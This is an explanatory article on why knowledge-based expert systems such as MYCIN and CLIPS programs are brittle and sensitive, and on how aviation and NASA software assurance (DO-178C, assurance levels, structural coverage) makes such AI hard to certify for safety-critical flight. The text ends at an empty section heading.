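# Brittleness of knowledge-based AI and the reliability barriers to using AI in safety-critical space and aviation missions

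## Knowledge-based systems and safety-critical software

A knowledge-based system is a computer program that stores explicit statements about some part of the world, such as the ways a pump can fail, separately from the general procedure that reasons with them. An expert system is a knowledge-based system that does a task normally done by a human specialist. Researchers and companies built many expert systems in the 1980s, and some did about as well as trained people in narrow fields. In *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, a study for NASA, Rushby (1988) describes a blind trial of MYCIN, a medical program that diagnosed infections and recommended treatment. The organisers mixed its recommendations with those of nine people, from students to faculty members, and asked a panel of experts to judge them all. The panel judged 65 per cent of MYCIN's recommendations correct, while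 none of the nine people scored above 62.5 per cent.

Knowledge-based systems can also fail badly and without warning on cases outside the field they were written for, a weakness engineers call brittleness. On an aircraft or spacecraft such a failure can kill people, and the authorities that approve flight software want evidence beforehand that dangerous failures will almost never happen. Engineers have found this evidence hard to produce for knowledge-based systems, which has limited what AI is allowed to do in flight.

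### The parts and the working cycle

Many expert systems store what they know as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then do this". For example, NASA's Johnson Space Center developed CLIPS, a tool for building such systems, between 1985 and 1996. CLIPS is still available, and the project's home page, *A Tool for Building Expert Systems*, has the manuals. The knowledge base of a CLIPS program contains the rules. A separate fact list contains what the program currently treats as true, both readings from outside and conclusions it has already reached. The inference engine compares the facts with the rules, selects a rule whose conditions hold and "fires" it by carrying out its actions.

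An invented example shows the cycle. Suppose that a program diagnoses faults in the cooling loop of a spacecraft, where a pump drives liquid coolant round a circuit of pipes, and that its knowledge base contains three rules:

1. If the pump is on and the flow of coolant is low, then record a flow fault.
2. If there is a flow fault and the pump's motor draws almost no current, then advise the crew to start the backup pump, and delete the flow fault.
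3. If there is a flow fault and the level in the coolant reservoir is falling, then report a leak, advise the crew to close the loop's valves, and delete the flow fault.

The fact list starts with four entries: the pump is on, the flow is low, the motor draws almost no current, and the reservoir level is falling. The engine checks every rule against these facts. Only rule 1 qualifies, because the list does not yet include a flow fault, so the engine puts rule 1 on the agenda, the list of rules that are ready to fire. It then fires rule 1, which adds "there is a flow fault" to the fact list, updates the agenda, and repeats the cycle. According to the CLIPS manual, the program continues until no rule is left on any agenda or it reaches a limit that the programmer has set.

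With the new fact added, rules 2 and 3 both qualify, and the engine has to choose between them. Rule 1 has already fired on these facts, so it does not fire again. If rule 3 fires first, the crew learn that there is a leak and that they need to close the valves. Rule 3 also removes the flow fault from the fact list, so rule 2 drops off the agenda and the program stops. If rule 2 fires first, the crew get advice to start the backup pump and no warning of a leak. The same facts and rules can therefore lead the crew either to stop the coolant or to pump it through a pipe that may be leaking.

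Conflict resolution is the method of choosing which ready rule fires first. In CLIPS, a programmer can give each rule a priority number, called its salience, and the ready rule with the highest salience fires first. One of seven strategies orders rules of equal salience. The default strategy puts the rules that most recently became ready at the top of the agenda, while others put first the rules with more conditions, or with fewer. Neither recency nor the number of conditions settles the cooling-loop case, because the same new fact made rules 2 and 3 ready, and each has two conditions. The order then depends on CLIPS's internal workings, including which rule the programmer defined first. *Conflict Resolution Strategies*, a section of the CLIPS manual, warns against relying on this order.

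A careful author would give rule 3 the higher salience. The need is easy to see with only three rules, but working systems were much larger. R1, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure its computers to customers' orders, had roughly 750 rules when its builders tested the first prototype in 1980 and about 3,500 by 1986.

### Rules, procedures and models

Conventional programs contain knowledge too, but as a sequence of steps. Rushby's illustration is the conversion of temperatures. A conventional program needs a branch for each direction: to get Celsius, subtract 32 from the Fahrenheit figure and multiply by 5/9; to get Fahrenheit, multiply the Celsius figure by 9/5 and add 32. A knowledge-based system can hold a single declaration,

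C = (F − 32) × 5/9,

along with a general reasoning component that finds values to satisfy an equation. If the user supplies F = 212, the component works out C = 100. If the user supplies C = 100, it solves the same equation for F. Nothing in the declaration fixes which quantity is the input, and a programmer who has to correct it corrects it once.

Riley, in *CLIPS*, gives an example closer to engineering, in which a device has overheated if any two of its sensors show bad readings. The version in C, a conventional language, checks every pair of sensors, and the programmer must remember to call it each time a reading changes. The CLIPS version is one short rule, which the inference engine re-checks automatically. Riley acknowledges that rule-based programs generally run more slowly. They also don't let the programmer set the order of events, which is convenient for office software but makes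 it harder to specify in advance exactly what the software will do.

The line between conventional and knowledge-based programs is not sharp. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, point out that even an ordinary payroll program contains knowledge of tax law. They reserve the term "knowledge-based" for programs that represent such knowledge explicitly and can use it with some flexibility. For example, an employee could ask a knowledge-based payroll system how two more deductions would change their tax bill, without anyone rewriting the program.

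The contents of a knowledge base matter as much as its separateness. Many expert systems contain rules of thumb, or "surface" knowledge, which link a symptom directly to a cause. MYCIN had rules that tied symptoms to diseases but, as Bobrow and colleagues note, no model of the body or of how a disease produces its symptoms. Other systems contain "deep" knowledge, a model of how a device works from which the program can derive consequences that nobody wrote down as rules. Sophie, a research program, could predict the behaviour of many kinds of physical device from first principles. When a device's real output differed from the prediction, Sophie used the same model to propose which part had broken.

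Rushby argues that the second approach, reasoning from models, suits machines better than medicine because somebody designed the machine and presumably knows how and why it works. However, Bobrow and colleagues judged model-based systems like Sophie too slow for large practical problems on the computers of 1986, and Rushby added that it can be hard to know which model applies to a given case. Abbott (1988) combined the two approaches in Draphys, a program for diagnosing faults in aircraft systems. Draphys used specific associations between symptoms and faults where it had them. For new faults, it reasoned at a more general level and gave a vaguer diagnosis.

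### Verification, validation and critical software

Verification means checking that software meets its written requirements. Validation means checking that the software, and the requirements themselves, serve the real need. NASA's current software rules, in effect since March 2022, say in *Appendix A. Definitions* that verification ensures that "you built it right" and validation that "you built the right thing".

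An expert system from SRI, the research institute where Rushby worked, illustrates verification. It planned how to load army vehicles and equipment onto transport aircraft, sometimes for dropping by parachute. Moving a tank along the hold shifts the aircraft's centre of gravity, so one requirement was that the aircraft's trim (its balance in flight) stay within set limits at every stage of unloading. A second, much simpler program can verify this by calculating the centre of gravity at each stage of each plan. Rushby calls this a minimum competency requirement, meaning a precise statement of what the system must always or never do, however well it otherwise performs. No such check exists for whether a plan is close to the best possible, because nobody can say exactly what the best plan is.

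Validating the same planner would mean checking whether the trim limits are right and whether loading crews can carry out the plans, for instance by trying some in real drops. If someone had copied the limits from a different aircraft's handbook, every plan could pass verification and still endanger the flight. Verification also depends on traceability, a documented link from each requirement to the code that meets it and the test that checks it. These links can't be made if no one has written down the requirements.

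Software is safety-critical if its failure could cause death or serious injury. A clear example is a knowledge-based controller that would monitor and control the air a space station crew breathed. *Statement of Aaron Cohen* (Cohen, 1985), presented to a US Senate subcommittee, includes this controller among the goals for the initial version of NASA's planned station. Software is mission-critical if its failure could lose the mission or the vehicle. The program that points an uncrewed probe's antenna at Earth is mission-critical because permanent loss of contact would mean losing the probe, though nobody would be hurt. NASA defines "safety-critical" more broadly, to include major damage and mission failure as well as severe injury. The narrower definition used here separates danger to people from danger to equipment.

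### Brittleness, sensitivity, bugs and broken hardware

The scope of a knowledge-based system is the range of situations for which its builders wrote and checked its knowledge. Brittleness is a sudden, large loss of performance when a situation falls outside that scope, usually without any warning from the system.

The invented cooling-loop program can show this brittleness. Suppose that the spacecraft turns away from the Sun and the loop grows far colder than the rules were written for. The cold thickens the coolant, which reduces the flow, and shrinks it, which lowers the level in the reservoir. Rule 1 fires, then rule 3, and the program reports a leak and advises the crew to close the valves, although nothing is leaking. With the valves shut, the coolant stops moving and keeps cooling, so the advice makes matters worse. The message on the screen looks exactly like the one for a real leak.

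No sensor broke in that example. In a hardware failure, the flow sensor might jam and report no flow while the coolant runs normally, and a second sensor would help. Running an identical copy of the system on a second computer does not help against brittleness, because both copies have the same gap in their rules.

An ordinary bug is different again. Rushby defines a software fault, or bug, as a defect that causes a failure when the program runs under certain conditions. If somebody had typed "high" instead of "low" in rule 1, the program would go wrong on the everyday cases it was written for, and a test on one of those cases would expose the mistake. Whether the missing rule about cold coolant is also a bug depends on the requirements, since Rushby defines a failure as a departure from what the user required. He observes that AI software generally has no written requirements, so users may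 accept a wrong diagnosis as reasonable until somebody strips down the engine. The rules seldom help, because the people who write them often leave the limits of the knowledge unstated.

Sensitivity is a large change in output caused by a small change in an input, in a stored constant, or in the order of rules. Johnson lists these three forms in *Validation of Highly Reliable, Real-Time Knowledge-Based Systems*, a 1988 paper from NASA's Langley Research Center. The cooling-loop program has all three. If "low" means less than 2 litres a minute, the program advises closing the valves at a reading of 1.99 but gives no advice at 2.01. Moving the threshold slightly has the same effect, and the order of rules 2 and 3 determines what the crew hear. All this can happen well inside the program's scope. Johnson treats sensitivity as a sign of likely errors and of values that must be very accurate,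 not as proof of an error. Older papers can be confusing because both Rushby and Johnson use "fragile" or "fragility" for sensitivity, while in everyday English these words suggest brittleness.

### Why the question arose in aerospace

In July 1984 the US Congress ordered NASA to set up a committee to identify systems for its planned space station that would advance automation and robotics. The law required their estimated cost to be at least a tenth of the cost of the whole station. Cohen, who chaired the committee, listed expert systems for distributing electrical power, holding the station's attitude, keeping it in orbit, navigating during rendezvous and diagnosing faults. The motive was partly to save labour, because, as Johnson explained, without some autonomy on board, large numbers of specialists on the ground would have to watch the station around the clock.

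There was already disagreement about how much risk the station could bear. NASA's *Advancing Automation and Robotics Technology for the Space Station* (1985), the committee's October progress report to Congress, reports that members of the station's programme office objected that strict safety and reliability requirements ruled out the more commercial approach to automation that the committee wanted. The committee replied that the station, unlike earlier space vehicles, would be a rather forgiving environment and a suitable test-bed. But three years later Johnson wrote that many of the systems offered for the station would cause loss of life if they failed in operation.

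Researchers also considered AI for aircraft cockpits. *An analysis of the application of AI* (Baron and Feehrer, 1985) studied the tasks of airline crews for NASA to find where AI might help. According to Rushby's summary, the most useful aids would be expert systems that monitor and diagnose faults, and planning assistants that advise on matters such as fuel and thrust. Ali, Scharnhorst and colleagues (1986) described a prototype of the first kind in *A Flight Expert System (FLES) For On-Board Fault Monitoring And Diagnosis*. They developed it because modern aircraft had so many warning devices that the warnings added to pilots' workload and made errors more likely. This work was still research, and Rushby reported in 1988 that no intelligent cockpit aid yet existed.

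Expectations for expert systems were also high outside NASA. In *Knowledge Science and Technology*, Gaines (2000) reprints a 1985 market projection in which expert systems grow about elevenfold by 1990, and remarks that the projections do not seem to have come true.

Johnson wrote in 1988 that a credible validation methodology for highly reliable knowledge-based systems "does not exist today". Developers relied on quick prototypes, review panels, testing, and tools that searched a rule base for contradictions and gaps. She thought these were necessary but insufficient for software on which lives depend, because the tools find only the types of error that someone has specified beforehand and a realistic knowledge base is too complex to test exhaustively. She also thought that keeping a human in charge did not remove the problem, because in an emergency a pilot has no time to study how an advisory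 system reached its conclusion and must be able to follow it at once.

Johnson's verdict is a specialist's judgement rather than an experimental result. Rushby's similar verdict is not independent confirmation, because he wrote his study under contract to Langley and Johnson drew on it. Conventional software had not yet met the standard she applied to AI either. She noted that bugs were still turning up in conventional life-critical programs and that the US Federal Aviation Administration had yet to certify a civil airliner with flight-critical digital avionics. Langley planned its first flight test of a simple knowledge-based application for the summer of 1988. The test involved logic for a cockpit control panel, which the developers had worked out as rules and then rewritten in C.

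## Why knowledge-based systems fail outside their scope

MYCIN is useful for studying brittleness because its builders at Stanford University published its weaknesses as well as its successes. Most of the evidence about why such programs fail comes from people who read the rules and worked out what the program would do. This analysis can explain how a failure happens but not how often it would happen in practice, and MYCIN never went into routine use.

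### What the blind trial measured

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes the blind trial in which MYCIN scored 65 per cent. A physician who did not know how the program worked chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, seven Stanford doctors and a medical student each prescribed drugs for every case based on the same written summaries, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing that one of the prescribers was a program.

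The specialists gave each prescriber 80 ratings. They accepted 52 of MYCIN's (65 per cent) and 50 of the best doctor's (62.5 per cent). MYCIN's lead over the group as a whole was larger, since the five faculty members averaged 55.5 per cent and the student scored 30 per cent. MYCIN also never failed to cover a treatable organism, while five of the nine human prescribers failed to at least once.

All ten cases in the MYCIN trial were meningitis, which the program's rules covered, and someone had already picked out the relevant facts for the summaries. Bobrow and colleagues recommend asking about both the level and the range of a program's expertise. The trial measured MYCIN's level of expertise on one disease but did not test its range.

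*Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) gives an example from outside MYCIN's scope. If a user tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, the program recommends two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic, and nothing else. McCarthy presumed that the drug would kill the bacteria, but that the patient would most likely die long before then, because cholera kills through fluid loss and the program does not recommend replacing the fluid. He was describing the program's output, and no patient was harmed. He expected a doctor to know that the diarrhoea needed treatment, and thought that MYCIN did reasonably well if its user had common sense and understood its limits.

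### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

McCarthy starts his explanation with MYCIN's ontology, the set of things its variables can stand for. The ontology includes bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. Patients are missing too, in the sense that the program collects facts about one patient but cannot compare two. So no rule could take into account that the patient might die before the treatment ended.

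In *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the same lecture, McCarthy adds that MYCIN does not predict the effects of a treatment. Its rules go straight from the facts about the patient to a recommendation. The doctors who supplied the rules had considered those effects, but only their conclusions went into the program. The cholera case also involves two processes at once, because the patient loses fluid while the antibiotic is killing the bacteria. McCarthy called finding a convenient way to express such simultaneous events a major unsolved problem of AI.

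MYCIN does sometimes warn the user about a gap in its knowledge. Doctors came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after the program was finished, and when a user enters a bacterium missing from its vocabulary, MYCIN displays "unrecognized response". The cholera gap is more dangerous because the program accepts the organism's name and continues without a warning.

Gaps like these are a normal result of how people build such programs. Rushby quotes the software engineer David Parnas, who observed that rules obtained by studying people turn out to be inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate. Developers then add a rule whenever they meet a case the existing rules do not handle. The knowledge base therefore covers the cases somebody has met, and nobody has a list of the others.

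### Assumptions that the rules leave out

A rule can be correct in nearly every case and still depend on an assumption its author never stated. Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, found many such rules in MYCIN when he tried to use it to teach medical students. He had expected it to be simple to adapt for teaching, and was surprised by how little it could explain.

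One of MYCIN's rules accounts for the fact that alcoholism makes certain kinds of bacterial meningitis more likely, but it applies only to patients over 17. The age condition keeps the program from asking about children's drinking and assumes that nobody under 18 is an alcoholic. The rule does not include this explanation. If a 16-year-old patient drinks heavily, the rule cannot fire, and the program loses the rule's evidence for two organisms.

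Clancey's other example is a real event, in which unusual winds carried the fungus coccidioides to the San Francisco Bay Area. It caused a form of meningitis there that people normally caught by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley. Clancey says that MYCIN's rules could not diagnose such a case. A doctor could, because the disease worked as it always had, except that people no longer had to travel to catch it.

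### Treating what is not recorded as false

Prolog, a language widely used for knowledge-based systems, is one of several rule languages that count a statement as false whenever the program fails to prove it. Johnson cites Prolog's "not" as an example of reasoning that differs from formal logic even though the rules look like logical sentences.

Under one MYCIN rule, the bacterium neisseria may be the cause of a patient's meningitis if the patient has a certain kind of rash and does not have leukaemia. The rule excludes leukaemia because leukaemia can cause the rash by itself. A straightforward Prolog version of the rule would be dangerous because the condition "does not have leukaemia" would hold for untested patients as well as for those who tested negative.

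Treating anything missing from a record as false is safe when the record is complete. If a railway timetable shows no train at three o'clock, there is no train. Lists of symptoms or known equipment faults are rarely that complete. MYCIN's developers wrote some of their guesses as rules, such as one that treats a round bacterium as positive when its result on a standard staining test is unknown. A reader can find and dispute such a rule, but a guess made by the inference engine does not appear among the rules.

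### Rules without reasons

MYCIN has a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule does not include this reason. Clancey points out that a doctor who knows the reason also knows when to break the rule. The doctor may decide to prescribe the drug because the infection might kill the child, while blackened teeth will not, but MYCIN has no basis for weighing the two risks.

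When asked "why?", the program could only show which rule it was working on and which goal the rule served. This explained its steps but gave no medical reasons for them.

Adding the reasons behind the rules is hard. When Clancey's team asked doctors to justify rules they followed every day, the doctors often could not, or answered slowly and tentatively. Clancey also found that a model of the disease was a poor substitute for the rules, because nobody can directly observe many of the steps in an infection. He concluded that a program needs the rules to reach a diagnosis quickly and the model to explain it and to handle cases the rules do not fit.

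### Rules that combine in ways nobody planned

Most of MYCIN's rules have a certainty factor, a number that expresses how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. The maximum is 1, and negative numbers count against the conclusion. When two rules support the same conclusion with factors X and Y, the program combines them as

X + Y(1 − X).

MYCIN, an expert system for diagnosing infections, treats any conclusion with a certainty factor of 0.2 or less as unknown. Suppose two rules each support an organism with a factor of 0.1. Together they give 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19, so the program ignores the organism. A third rule of 0.1 raises the total to 0.271, and the program now considers it. No single rule would have this effect alone, and whoever wrote the third may not have known about the other two.

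How an author divides up a rule can also change the certainty of its conclusion. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter from the MYCIN team's account of the project, explains that "if A or B or C, then D" is not equivalent to three separate rules with the same certainty factor. With a factor of 0.4 and all three conditions certain, the single rule gives D a certainty of 0.4, while the three separate rules give 0.784.

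The team argued about this by email in February 1976, while Victor Yu was writing the meningitis rules, many with factors below 0.2. Clancey objected that small pieces of evidence could add up to a conclusion in combinations that no doctor would find sensible. Jan Aikins, also on the team, wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a rule without harming the system. Yu thought his pieces of evidence were independent, and he had chosen the factors on a consistent scale. His rules then did well in the blind trial, so the problem Clancey described did not appear in those ten cases. However, the trial did not test what happens when someone outside the team adds a rule.

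Johnson explains that reviewers miss such problems because they read a knowledge base one piece at a time, and the interactions between pieces are hard to picture.

### No record of the system's own limits

A certainty factor measures only how strongly the rules support a conclusion, not whether the rules suit the case. MYCIN could therefore identify an organism with high certainty in a patient whose main danger was something else.

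McCarthy asked medical experts whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN to doctors for their computers. Some thought so, if somebody kept its knowledge up to date. Others said it was nowhere near usable outside experiments because it could not detect when a case was beyond its limits. McCarthy wondered whether this second view came partly from programmers' low opinion of their users, since a doctor could read about the limits in the documentation.

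Programmers can write rules that make a system decline certain cases, such as any infection of the intestines, but these rules only exclude cases somebody has thought of. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) describes a hypothetical program for diagnosing skin diseases that decides a ten-year-old car with reddish spots has measles, because nobody writing its rules thought to require that the patient be alive.

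### The three sensitivities in numbers

MYCIN's rules supply a numerical example of each of Johnson's three sensitivities.

The order in which rules fire can change a knowledge-based system's conclusions. One MYCIN rule makes a guess when nothing else is known about whether an organism needs oxygen. It suggests two types of organism, each with a certainty factor of 0.5. Another rule might conclude from a laboratory result, with a factor of 0.6, that the organism belongs to a third type. If the laboratory rule fires first, the guess no longer applies, and the program has one candidate at 0.6. If the guess fires first, the program has three candidates, at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. MYCIN's designers avoided this by making the engine leave such guesses until last.

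**Input values.** Another rule uses the amount of protein in the fluid around the brain. It gives a fungal infection a factor of −0.6 at a reading of 40 and +0.1 at 41. Suppose that other evidence has already given a fungal infection 0.3. At 41 the total is 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.37, which is above the cut-off. When two factors have opposite signs, the program adds them and divides by 1 minus the smaller absolute value. At 40 the total is (0.3 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.3), or about −0.43, so a one-unit difference in the reading makes the program drop the fungal infection.

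An early version of MYCIN subtracted the evidence against a conclusion from the evidence for it. Eight or nine supporting rules could bring the evidence in favour to 0.999, but one opposing rule with a stored factor of 0.8 then reduced the result to 0.199. This was just under the cut-off, so the program discarded the conclusion. If the stored factor had been 0.79, the result would have been 0.209 and the program would have kept the conclusion. The team noticed that the subtraction caused wrong inferences and changed the formula. The new formula gives 0.995 when the opposing factor is 0.8.

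These examples show that sensitivity is possible, but experiments are needed to determine how much it matters in practice. In 1979 Clancey and Gregory Cooper reran the ten cases from the blind trial after rounding every certainty factor to a coarser scale. With five steps, for example, the only positive values left were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

| Steps on the scale | Cases with the same list of organisms | Cases with a different treatment |
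|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |

The treatment rarely changed, even when the list of organisms did. The team explained that one drug often works against many organisms. *Sensitivity Analysis*, a lecture note from the University of Texas, adds that, as a precaution, MYCIN treats every organism above the cut-off. The experiment is reassuring about MYCIN's constants on cases inside its scope, but it did not vary the inputs or the order of the rules. A spacecraft controller that must either open or close a valve also has no single action that works in both cases, as one drug can for several organisms.

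### Too little general knowledge

Researchers in the 1980s disagreed about what caused brittleness and so about how to fix it. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that programs lacked general knowledge. They compared an expert system's competence to a high plateau that ends in a cliff. People also do worse outside their expertise, but their performance declines more gradually because they can draw on more general knowledge. An engineer with an unfamiliar circuit can fall back on basic electronics, handbook data, an analogy with leaking pipes, or switching it off and on again.

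Lenat and Feigenbaum did not think that general knowledge could replace specialised knowledge. Dendral, a chemistry program that Feigenbaum helped to build, had to find the structure of a molecule with 20 carbon atoms, 43 hydrogen atoms and one nitrogen atom. Almost 43 million arrangements were possible, and Dendral's specialised rules cut them to one. Lenat and Feigenbaum had many examples like this of the value of specialised knowledge, but admitted that they had less evidence for the value of broad knowledge.

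General knowledge would help with the car and the measles. It might also help with cholera, if the program knew that people die when they lose too much fluid. But the program would still need a way to reason about the drug and the fluid loss together, and McCarthy thought nobody had one. More facts would also not fix the jump between protein readings of 40 and 41.

Lenat tried to provide the missing breadth with Cyc, a knowledge base of common sense. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued in *CYC* that machine learning, automatic programming and language understanding had all struggled to grow because they lacked a large base of real-world knowledge. Lenat (1995) recalls the plan to write a million statements by hand. He reasoned that learning happens at the edge of what one already knows, so a program needed these statements before it could learn much on its own.

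The project went far beyond its million items. According to a Cognitive World column that defends Cyc, it contains 15 million, most of them general, such as "If you own something, you own all its parts". People can evidently write down large amounts of common sense, but Cyc did not become the general learner that Lenat had planned, and its staff kept adding knowledge by hand for decades.

Project Halo was a more controlled test. Vulcan, a company founded by Paul Allen, paid three teams to encode 70 pages of a school chemistry syllabus, then set their programs questions that the teams had not seen. Vulcan reported in 2004 that the programs did about as well as the median student. The team that built on Cyc did no better than the two that lacked Cyc's general knowledge. Encoding cost roughly $10,000 a page. Because the questions all came from the syllabus, the results are little evidence of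 how the programs would perform outside it. They do suggest that general knowledge adds little within a system's scope, and that widening the scope by hand is expensive.

### Too little learning

John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, blamed brittleness on fixed rules. In *Escaping Brittleness*, published in 1986, he proposed programs that apply many simple rules in parallel, strengthen those that lead to success, and breed new rules from the strong ones. Such a program could adapt to situations its designers had not foreseen.

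Frey and Slate later tested a similar system on recognising printed letters. They trained it on part of a set of 20,000 labelled examples, from which it learned its own rules for telling letters apart. The best version identified a little over 80 per cent of new letters correctly. This shows that a program can find rules without an expert. But the new letters were of the same kind as the training examples, so the test did not measure how well the system worked outside its scope.

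A system that learns from examples is limited by its data instead of by its author's foresight, and changes in the data are now a central concern for authorities that approve learned components for aircraft. A system that keeps learning in use could adapt further, but it would make mistakes first. Such mistakes are acceptable in reading letters but not in controlling a cabin's air supply.

### Expertise that is not made of rules

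The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, thought the whole knowledge-based approach was mistaken. *From Socrates to Expert Systems* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1986) describes five stages of skill, from novice to expert. Beginners follow rules, while experts recognise a situation from their experience of particular cases and respond to it. Asking experts for their rules therefore yields only what a beginner would use. The brothers' later paper, *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, argues that rules cannot capture common sense or even produce expert systems as good as experts.

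Clancey's doctors, who could not justify the rules they followed, give some support to this account of expertise. The claim about performance has less support, because other specialists judged that MYCIN did as well as specialists, at least on ten written cases. A program can match an expert on a narrow task without thinking like one. The brothers' argument is stronger at the edge of a program's scope, where an expert notices that a case looks odd but a list of rules provides no such feeling.

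### Narrowness as the source of success

Bobrow and colleagues saw narrowness more as the reason expert systems worked at all than as a defect. They thought a builder should choose a narrow task, define it clearly, and expect to keep extending the program.

R1, the program that configured Digital's computers, handled over 97 per cent of orders for one family of computers by 1986. About half of the 2,500 or so rules that its builders had added since the first prototype widened the program's scope. About 35 per cent dealt with new types of computer, and another 15 per cent enlarged the task, for instance to include floor layouts. The whole effort took more than 50 person-years. Digital nearly cancelled the project three times because people expected an expert from the start and the prototype kept making mistakes.

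R1's domain was also easier to describe, because Digital designed the computers itself and kept a database of their parts, so its staff could find out exactly what the program had to cover. Doctors have no such complete description of a patient. A spacecraft falls between the two, since engineers know its parts but not every way that conditions in space will affect them. Even when a program's task is narrow, someone can still give it a case outside that task.

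### What language models change

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns from an enormous range of text instead of hand-written rules, and gains much of the general knowledge that Lenat's team tried to type in. If a user describes McCarthy's cholera patient to a current model, the reply will normally include replacing the lost fluid. Broad knowledge does seem to make failure outside a system's specialty less abrupt, as Lenat and Feigenbaum expected, but the models acquired that knowledge by learning, which is closer to Holland's remedy.

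Models can still fail suddenly, giving a false answer in the same fluent style as a true one. In 2025 Adam Kalai of OpenAI and colleagues traced part of this problem to how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even an unlikely guess can only help. They suggest stating a confidence threshold and deducting points for errors. If the threshold is 75 per cent, a wrong answer loses three points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. This would reward a model for recognising the limits of its knowledge, which MYCIN had no means of doing.

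AI models also remain sensitive to irrelevant input. In 2025, Meghana Rajeev and colleagues found that adding unrelated sentences to mathematics problems, such as a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, made the reasoning models of that time much more likely to answer wrongly. Newer models are considerably stronger, but their developers still cannot list in advance the inputs that will cause such errors.

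Language models are also harder to inspect than the older systems. Clancey could find the assumption about teenage drinkers by reading a rule with the number 17 in it. A language model's knowledge is spread over billions of numerical settings instead of written as rules, and nobody writes down its scope before training it.

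## How reliable flight software must be, and what testing can prove

Before an airliner carries passengers, its manufacturer must work out what could happen if each of its systems failed. The worst possible effect determines how rare the failure must be and how rigorously the developers must work. NASA grades its own software in a similar way. The most dangerous failures must be far rarer than engineers can confirm by running the software and waiting to see whether it fails.

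### From the worst effect to an assurance level

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves civil aircraft in the United States, standardised the criteria for judging the safety of an airliner's systems in its rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024). Its guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one acceptable way to comply. Manufacturers classify possible failures by their worst effect, and each class has a limit on its average probability per flight hour. The effect also determines the software's assurance level, which sets how rigorously its developers must work. Part of this work is measuring structural coverage, which is how much of a program's internal structure the tests have exercised.

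| Worst effect of a failure | Highest probability per flight hour | Assurance level | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | Every condition changes a decision by itself |
| Hazardous: a few deaths or serious injuries, or a crew that can barely cope | 1 in 10 million | B | Every decision goes both ways |
| Major: much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | Every statement runs |
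| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | None |

The limit of one in a billion comes from a rough calculation. Regulators wanted all of an airliner's systems together to cause no more than one catastrophic accident in 10 million flight hours, and they assumed that about 100 different failures could cause one. Dividing the allowed risk equally among those failures gives each a limit of one in a billion per flight hour, as MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability* shows.

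Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this limit is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one such failure in a given system, and an aircraft has many critical systems. European guidance, which the training firm Sassofia (2024) reproduces, also tells designers to assume that any single component can fail, however unlikely.

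Engineers can estimate how often a pump or a computer chip will break because many identical ones have worn out before. Software, which does not wear out, fails when it meets an input that its developers handled wrongly, and nobody knows in advance how often that will happen. The aviation industry therefore gives software an assurance level instead of a failure probability.

Two industry standards govern this process. Under ARP4754, developers list the aircraft's functions and assign each a level based on the worst effect if it stops or misbehaves. They then assign levels to the hardware and software that perform each function. The design can lower the level an item needs. For instance, if a catastrophe requires two independently developed items to go wrong together, both may be level B instead of A.

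DO-178C then lists what software developers must do at each level. It gives no method for predicting a program's failure rate from how it was developed. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes its explanation that "currently available methods did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini criticised an earlier edition for the same position. They argued that this meant regulators required a very low failure probability, could not confirm it, and accepted weaker evidence instead.

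### What level A demands

Level A has 71 objectives, and someone other than the developer must check 30 of them. The developers write down what the software must do, then refine these requirements until a programmer can turn them into code. They must be able to trace every requirement to its code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement.

Engineers write the tests from the requirements and use structural coverage to find what the tests missed. Suppose a conventional version of the cooling-loop program contains the line "if the flow is low and the reservoir level is falling, close the valves". Level C needs one test, in which both conditions hold and the valves close. Level B adds a test in which the valves stay open. Level A needs three tests: one in which both conditions hold, one in which the flow is normal but the level is falling, and one in which the flow is low but the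 level is steady. Together they show that each condition can change the result by itself. If the tests never reach some part of the code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

Knowledge-based systems fit this scheme badly. Their builders often have no written requirements to trace. Their conditions are also in the knowledge base, which the inference engine reads as data, so testing a few rules might run every line of the engine and leave hundreds of other rules untested. A developer can avoid this second problem by translating the rules into ordinary code, as Langley's engineers did for their cockpit panel. However, structural coverage measures only the code that exists, so it would not reveal that nobody had written a rule for cold coolant.

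Conventional software certified under DO-178 has a good record. Levy and Perl (2026) report in *Bounding the Black Box* that nobody has attributed a commercial aircraft crash to a failure of such software. This record counts only failures in which the software departed from its requirements. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings led a flight-control function to push the nose down repeatedly. The software met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe. Congress passed a law in response in 2020, and the FAA's 2024 guidance carries out the law's instruction that manufacturers clearly document certain failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them.

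### NASA's classes and independent checks

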